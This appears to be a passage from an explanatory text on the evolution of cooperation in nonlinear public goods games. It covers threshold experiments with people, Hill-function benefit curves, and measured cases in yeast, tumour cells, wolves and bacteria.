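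Learning more about the provision point during the game can help, but only if the information is precise. Halfway through the game, Hurlstone and colleagues told some groups that the provision point was between $84 and $156, and others that it was between $108 and $132. The wider range had little effect. The narrower one raised average contributions to $124, and 70 per cent of groups reached $120. With ten groups per condition, though, the difference from 30 per cent could be due to chance. Only 20 per cent gave the $132 ($22 per player) that would have guaranteed reaching the provision point.

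### Contributions and cooperation thresholds

In the linear lake game, people cleaned up 12 per cent of their tokens even though b/c was 2, below the ratio of 3 that cooperation needs to spread in a very large population with groups of three. This does not contradict the threshold, which describes which strategy spreads when copies of players who earn more replace those who earn less. The experiment measured what people chose, with no such replacement.

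The volunteer's dilemma shows that results from a single decision can be misleading. In the group of 103, the 21 per cent who volunteered ended up with €5 and everyone else with €10. If people had played again and copied the higher earners, the share of volunteers would have fallen towards the equilibrium of less than 1 per cent. A one-off game can show whether people notice that their contribution might be decisive, and how many are willing to contribute before they have any experience of the game, but not where that share would settle with repeated play.

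It also can't show how cooperation starts from almost nothing. Some strangers arrive in the laboratory already willing to contribute, which in a step game may put cooperation above a tipping point that a rare new trait could not pass. When experiments keep the same partners over many rounds, players can reward or punish each other's past behaviour, which may make cooperation profitable at a lower b/c. A closer test of the thresholds would begin with very few cooperators, form new groups in every round, tell players what each strategy earned, and repeat this for many values of b/c.

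### Habits from nonlinear games

Contributing to a one-off linear game always costs a self-interested player more than it returns, so people's willingness to give needs its own explanation. *Why humans might help strangers* considers whether people use strategies that evolved in games with nonlinear benefits. In some of these games, helping benefits the helper when few others help, even among strangers who will never meet again. People may also learn to help during their own lives. Someone used to tasks that fail without enough helpers could reasonably start by helping, and then do the same in a laboratory game where helping loses them money.

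The experiments give several reasons to doubt this idea, although it fits the evidence that many real goods are nonlinear. People distinguish between step and linear returns, cleaning up nearly three times as many tokens in the step version of the lake game as in the linear one. Someone with a habit from the volunteer's dilemma should contribute less when others contribute more, but players in Wang, Hilbe and Zhang's linear game contributed more when their partners had done so. And if experience with nonlinear goods had taught people when to help, they should do well in the volunteer's dilemma itself, but they volunteered far too often in large groups.

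Other explanations account for the same giving. People may be used to dealing with acquaintances they will meet again, or they may behave as if somebody could be watching because wrongly assuming privacy is the more harmful mistake. Helping a stranger can also be a way to find a cooperative partner, and in daily life people can often help a little at a time and stop if the other person doesn't reciprocate. *Ancestral social environments plus nonlinear benefits can explain cooperation in human societies* combines nonlinear benefits with a past in which people cooperated mainly with kin. Nearly all of these accounts treat giving in an anonymous one-off game as a by-product of behaviour that is beneficial in other settings, so we can't determine which is right from the giving alone.

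Critics of such accounts reply that people do not blindly follow habits. *Why humans might help strangers* notes that people cooperate less when their choices are anonymous or an interaction is about to end, and that they can quickly adapt their rules of thumb to a laboratory game. This is strong evidence against a fixed habit, but weaker evidence against a first guess that people correct with experience. The decline in contributions over the rounds of a linear game looks like such a correction, but it would also occur if reciprocators gradually matched the free riders in their group. Researchers could separate these explanations by training some people in a step game and others in a linear one, then having everyone play a single linear round with new partners.

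## Measured benefit curves in microbes, tumours and group hunters

In an experiment, the experimenter chooses the benefit function, but biologists studying nature have to measure it, along with the cost of contributing and the number of individuals that share the good. Archetti, Scheuring and Yu (2020), in *The Non-Tragedy of the Non-Linear Commons*, point out that group size is hard to estimate for cells because nobody knows exactly how far their molecules spread. For animals that hunt or keep watch together, the cost is the hard quantity to estimate.

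Even without these numbers, some observations can rule out a linear benefit. With linear benefits and a fixed cost, the same type should take over a mixed population whatever its starting share, and if b exceeds c, average growth should be highest when everyone cooperates. Stable coexistence, a tipping point, or fastest growth at an intermediate share of cooperators would each suggest a curve.

### The Hill function

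Biochemists usually describe the effect of a molecule with the Hill function:

effect = maximum × y^H / (K^H + y^H)

Here y is the concentration, K is the concentration that produces half the maximum effect, and H is the Hill coefficient, which sets the steepness. If H is 1, each equal increase in concentration adds less to the effect than the one before, as in the Michaelis–Menten equation for simple enzymes. If H is above 1, the curve is S-shaped, and as H grows it approaches a step at K. Going from 10 to 90 per cent of the maximum effect takes an 81-fold rise in concentration at H = 1, a 9-fold rise at H = 2 and a 3-fold rise at H = 4.

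To see what steepness does to cooperation, take groups of five in a very large mixed population, put K at 2.5 producers, and scale each curve so that the full-group benefit is b:

| Hill coefficient | b/c for rare cooperators to increase | b/c for any cooperation to persist |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.33 | 2.33 |
| 2 | 5.8 | 3.99 |
| 4 | 38 | 3.55 |
| 10 | about 9,500 | 2.91 |
| Step (m = 3) | none | 2.67 |

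A gentle curve lets cooperators increase from low numbers at less than half the threshold of 5 for linear benefits. At H = 2, they already need a ratio above 5. Steeper curves make it almost impossible for cooperation to start, although they make existing cooperation easier to maintain.

The benefit curve may also evolve, since mutations can change how cells respond to a molecule. In *Evolution of optimal Hill coefficients in nonlinear public goods games*, Archetti and Scheuring (2016) let the curve's shape evolve along with cooperation. The outcome depended on whether individuals or the whole population controlled the output, but intermediate or high Hill coefficients often evolved, and some curves were almost steps. They conclude that modellers who don't know the shape of a biological benefit should assume an S-shape or a step. Their advice comes from a model, though, and the best-known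 microbial example has a different shape.

### Yeast that digest sugar outside the cell

Most of the sugar that yeast cells release with the enzyme invertase drifts away. Gore, Youk and van Oudenaarden (2009), in *Snowdrift game dynamics and facultative cheating in yeast*, made strains that lack the enzyme and let them compete with producers. Growth rose with glucose concentration but levelled off, so the benefit was concave. In most cases the two strains ended up coexisting, as *Cooperation and the Fate of Microbial Societies* recounts. This happened even in well-mixed cultures, where a producer has no lasting neighbours.

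This result depends on both concavity and the small share of sugar that producers keep. A culture contains so many cells that one cell's contribution to the shared sugar is negligible, so producers gain from producing only because they capture about 1 per cent of the sugar they make before it escapes. If the benefit were linear, that 1 per cent would always be worth b/100, and producers would gain only if b > 100c, as in groups of 100.

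Suppose instead that the benefit rises with the square root of the sugar a cell receives. When producers are rare, the sugar a producer captures is nearly all it gets, and it is worth b/10. When every cell produces, the same captured sugar adds only about b/200. Rare producers therefore increase if b > 10c, but they take over completely only if b > 200c. At b = 40c, the population settles at about 3.6 per cent producers, whereas with linear benefits they would disappear.

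Archetti, Scheuring and Yu argue that a private benefit only reduces the producer's cost, so it cannot explain why a public good persists. That holds if the private benefit is constant, but in yeast its value falls as other cells supply more sugar, and this change makes the mixture stable. *Increased privatization of a public resource leads to spread of cooperation* reports that cooperation spread in a microbial population when more of the resource stayed private.

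The cost of producing invertase is not fixed either. According to *Games microbes play*, a conference talk on the same yeast system, glucose represses invertase production in normal cells, so they cooperate only when competing against cheaters. Their costs are therefore lower when glucose is plentiful, which should leave more cells with the invertase gene than a fixed cost would.

Wild yeast is mixed too: about a tenth of strains do not secrete invertase (Meadows 2010, *The Upside of Slackers*). MacLean, Fuentes-Hernandez and colleagues (2010), in *A Mixture of "Cheats" and "Co-Operators" Can Enable Maximal Group Benefit*, studied why a mixture of producers and non-producers yielded more yeast than producers alone. Both types can also take up sucrose directly, so non-producers do not depend entirely on their neighbours.

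The higher yield is evidence against a linear benefit with a fixed cost, but it doesn't explain why non-producers persist. The share of cooperators that is best for the group usually differs from the share that selection maintains. In the volunteer's dilemma with five players and b = 4c, for example, average payoff peaks at 53 per cent cooperators, but the population settles at 29 per cent.

### Growth factors in tumour cells

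Tumour cells can also benefit from molecules that their neighbours produce without producing them themselves. Many secrete growth factors, which make nearby cells divide faster or survive longer. Archetti, Ferraro and Christofori (2015), in *Heterogeneity for IGF-II production maintained by public goods dynamics*, tested one of these, insulin-like growth factor II, with pancreatic tumour cells from mice. One cell line produced the factor, and the other came from mice that lacked the gene for it.

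They first added different amounts of the factor to non-producers. Growth followed an S-shaped curve, and at high concentrations the non-producers outgrew the producers, which shows that producing the factor slows growth. Non-producers also grew better in fluid taken from producer cultures, but not in fluid from their own cultures.

The researchers then mixed the two lines at different starting shares and followed them with a fluorescent marker. They also varied the amount of serum, a nutrient fluid that contains growth factors of its own. More serum makes the cells' own production less valuable, so it should act like a lower b/c. The results were:

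- With plenty of serum, producers declined rapidly.
- With little serum, producers increased, although non-producers never disappeared completely.
- With intermediate amounts, the two types coexisted, but producers sometimes died out if they started at a low share.

This pattern, with a tipping point below a stable mixture, is expected when the benefit function is S-shaped. Growth was also fastest at an intermediate share of producers.

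Serum might have changed the shape of the benefit curve as well as the size of the benefit. If serum already supplies some growth factor, the cells start further along the curve and need fewer producers to reach the steep part. That alone would lower both the tipping point and the stable share. A lower b/c would instead raise the tipping point and lower the stable share. The five-day changes in the cultures were consistent with the second pattern.

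The evidence is weakest on how concentration depends on the number of producers. The experiment measured growth against concentration, and the model assumed an S-shaped benefit in groups of a chosen size, such as 10 or 30 cells. *Neighborhood size-effects shape growing population dynamics in evolutionary public goods games*, which fits another model to the same data, notes that nobody measured or estimated how many cells shared the factor. The experiment therefore supports the predicted kind of outcome but cannot test a numerical threshold for b/c.

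Archetti, Ferraro and Christofori suggest that selection for cells that produce growth factors could explain why some tumours return after drugs have reduced those factors. With less factor available, a tumour needs more producers for the same effect. Growth slows at first, but selection then increases the proportion of producers. They did not test this explanation in patients.

### Wolves hunting elk and bison

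MacNulty, Smith and colleagues (2012), in *Nonlinear effects of group size on the success of wolves hunting elk*, analysed 469 encounters between wolves and elk in Yellowstone National Park, where observers could recognise 94 wolves individually. They divided each hunt into attacking a herd, selecting one animal and killing it. Success at each stage rose with the number of wolves taking part but levelled off at three or four.

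MacNulty and colleagues also found that beyond about four wolves, an individual was less likely to do its part in the hunt, even after allowing for age and body weight. The decline was steepest for killing, the most dangerous stage, and wolves without pups held back more than breeding wolves. Clumsy companions did not explain the plateau, and larger groups took no longer to succeed. They conclude that wolves in large groups were free riding. Scheel and Packer had earlier found that lions also hold back in large groups, but they saw too few kills to connect this with hunting success.

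MacNulty, Tallian and colleagues (2014), in *Influence of Group Size on the Success of Wolves Hunting Bison*, repeated the analysis for prey that is about three times harder to kill:

| | Elk | Bison |
|---|---|---|
| Success of a single wolf | 14% | 1% |
| Increase in the odds of success per extra wolf, before levelling off | 44% | 40% |
| Group size at which success levels off | 4 | 11 |
| Plausible range | 2–6 | 9–13 |

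Applying these odds to a single wolf's success rate gives rough benefit curves. With elk, the first wolf adds 14 percentage points and each of the next three adds 5 to 7. With bison, the second wolf adds less than half a point and the eleventh adds about 5. An extra wolf therefore helps more in small groups when the prey is elk and more in large groups when it is bison.

The data do not determine the exact shapes of the curves. For killing elk, a model in which group size had no effect fitted almost as well as the best model. For capturing bison, a model with no plateau fitted almost as well as the best. The bison study recorded group success rather than each wolf's effort, so it is not direct evidence that wolves cooperate more when hunting bison.

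A more basic difficulty is that these curves plot success against the number of wolves present at each stage, including some that were holding back, whereas B(j) is the benefit when j individuals cooperate. If free riding causes the plateau, success might have kept rising had every wolf made a full effort. Archetti, Scheuring and Yu nevertheless treat the elk curve as B(j). With an assumed cost, they find that cooperation could persist if b/c is above about 5, and that the tipping point disappears above about 12.5. These thresholds are meant to predict when wolves will cooperate, but they are calculated from a curve that already includes free riding.

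Wolves are also a poor test of whether cooperation requires kinship, because packs are mostly families and a wolf that brings down an elk may be feeding its own pups or siblings. Meat is not a pure public good, since a larger group divides the same carcass among more animals.

### Are natural public goods ever linear?

Archetti, Scheuring and Yu make two claims. The first is that biological public goods are almost always nonlinear, and that nobody has described a linear one in nature. The second is that cooperation can therefore persist without enforcement, and without assortment, meaning any tendency of cooperators to meet one another. Their evidence includes several studies of bacteria:

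| Organism | Good | Finding | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Escherichia coli* | Molecule that induces antibiotic resistance | Growth rises along an S-shaped curve | Coexistence |
| *Escherichia coli* | Indole, which helps other cells survive antibiotics | Growth peaks at an intermediate share of producers | Coexistence |
| *Pseudomonas putida* | Pyoverdine, which collects iron | Growth levels off | Coexistence |
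| *Bacillus subtilis* | Removal of toxic acetate | Fewer than 15% of cells are enough | Cells switch production on and off at random |

The first claim is convincing for molecules, since a cell's response to a molecule cannot increase without limit. But the curves for yeast and *Pseudomonas* are concave from the start, so they have no tipping point and don't support the claim that most of the curves are S-shaped. The evidence for coexistence varies in quality. The title of the *Pseudomonas* study (Becker and colleagues, 2018) says that the public good "transiently" increased cooperativity, which is a weaker finding than a stable mixture.

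The second claim needs more than a curved benefit. Archetti, Scheuring and Yu accept that relatedness is necessary when costs are very high, as for the sterile workers of social insects. But even moderate costs can be too high in large groups. An approximation in *How to Analyze Models of Nonlinear Public Goods* shows why. If s is the steepness of an S-shaped curve measured against the share of cooperators, the steepest slope is bs/4. One individual changes that share by only 1/n, so its contribution adds at most about bs/(4n). Cooperation can then persist without assortment only if

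b/c > 4n/s

With s = 10 and groups of 1,000 cells, the ratio must exceed 400. That is well below the linear threshold of 1,000 but still very high, and it doubles if twice as many cells share the good. Whether the curve is enough to sustain cooperation therefore depends on group size, which cell experiments rarely measure.

### Which game do *Myxococcus* bacteria play?

*Myxococcus xanthus* is a soil bacterium that moves in swarms and feeds on other microbes. Its cells secrete enzymes that kill prey and break it open, and any nearby cell can absorb the nutrients. *The Limits of Our Explanation* (Khan, 2024) uses this species to show how hard it is to tell which game an organism is playing.

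Biologists often describe this hunting as a linear public goods game, which makes it a puzzle that needs a special explanation. Khan considers the usual candidates and finds the evidence for each inconclusive:

- Relatedness may be too low. In one study, eight out of ten fruiting bodies, the structures in which these bacteria form spores, contained genetically different cells.
- The cells can recognise relatives, but they do so by touch, whereas the nutrients from dead prey are available to strangers too.
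- Signals between cells may not coordinate the hunt, because each cell may simply be responding to chemicals from the prey.
- There is little evidence that the bacteria punish cells that contribute nothing to a hunt.

If the benefit is a step or an S-shaped curve instead, producers and non-producers could coexist without any of these mechanisms, but nobody has shown that this is the right model either. Some observations suggest that single cells can kill prey, which would mean B(1) is above zero and there is no strict provision point. Some killing also requires contact with the prey, so the attacker may get more of the food than others do. Researchers have not measured how much free riding occurs during these hunts.

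Khan adds that hunting may not be a separate game. The same genes may affect swarming, spore formation and hunting, so a mutant that makes less enzyme could be worse at swarming or forming spores. And if swarming already brings relatives together, cooperation in hunting could result from that. Measuring how much prey a swarm digests at different proportions of producers would show the benefit curve, but not whether either of these possibilities is true.

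### Shape or clustering

Clustering can produce some of the same outcomes as a curved benefit. Daughter cells in a tissue or on a dish usually stay next to each other, so either clustering or a curved benefit could explain why producers persist there.

Archetti (2014), *Stable Heterogeneity for the Production of Diffusible Factors in Cell Populations*, simulates cells on a square lattice that release molecules which spread beyond their immediate neighbours. With linear benefits, one cell type always died out. S-shaped benefits allowed coexistence under a wide range of conditions, while concave benefits allowed it only under narrow conditions. How the molecule's effect faded with distance made little difference. An earlier model by Scheuring, with cells in a line, occasionally produced coexistence with linear benefits too, so coexistence is good evidence of nonlinear benefits but doesn't prove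 them.

The share of producers is less informative, because clustering changes it even if the curve stays the same. Archetti, Ferraro and Christofori simulated tumour cells on an irregular network and found fewer producers when the growth factor spread further. *Games microbes play* reports that spatial structure always helped cooperators in yeast, contrary to a prediction by Hauert and Doebeli. Coexistence in well-mixed yeast is therefore clearer evidence for an effect of the curve than results from a colony growing on a surface, which combine the effects of the curve and clustering.

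In the *E. coli* experiment on antibiotic resistance, Chuang and colleagues repeatedly divided the bacteria at random into small groups. Producers grew more slowly than non-producers, but groups with more producers grew faster, so the overall share of producers could still rise. Critics say that this is selection between groups, even though the groups were random, and that models of nonlinear public goods include it because groups form in every generation.

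In *Cooperation in public goods game does not require assortment*, Károlyi and Scheuring use a model with no separate groups. Each individual plays with randomly chosen neighbours, and then randomly chosen pairs compare payoffs. In a large population, this leads to the same replicator equation and stable mixtures as a model with separate groups. Cooperators and defectors can therefore coexist in a population that is not divided into groups, but the model cannot show whether a particular population is well mixed.

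In their model, the stable share of cooperators rises as population density falls, until cooperators take over, but below a critical density they suddenly disappear. In the step game with m = 3 and b = 4c, for example, the stable share is 71 per cent in groups of five, 90 per cent in groups of four and 100 per cent in groups of three, and two players can never produce the good. Cell cultures become denser as they grow, so the number of cells that share a molecule may change during a single experiment.
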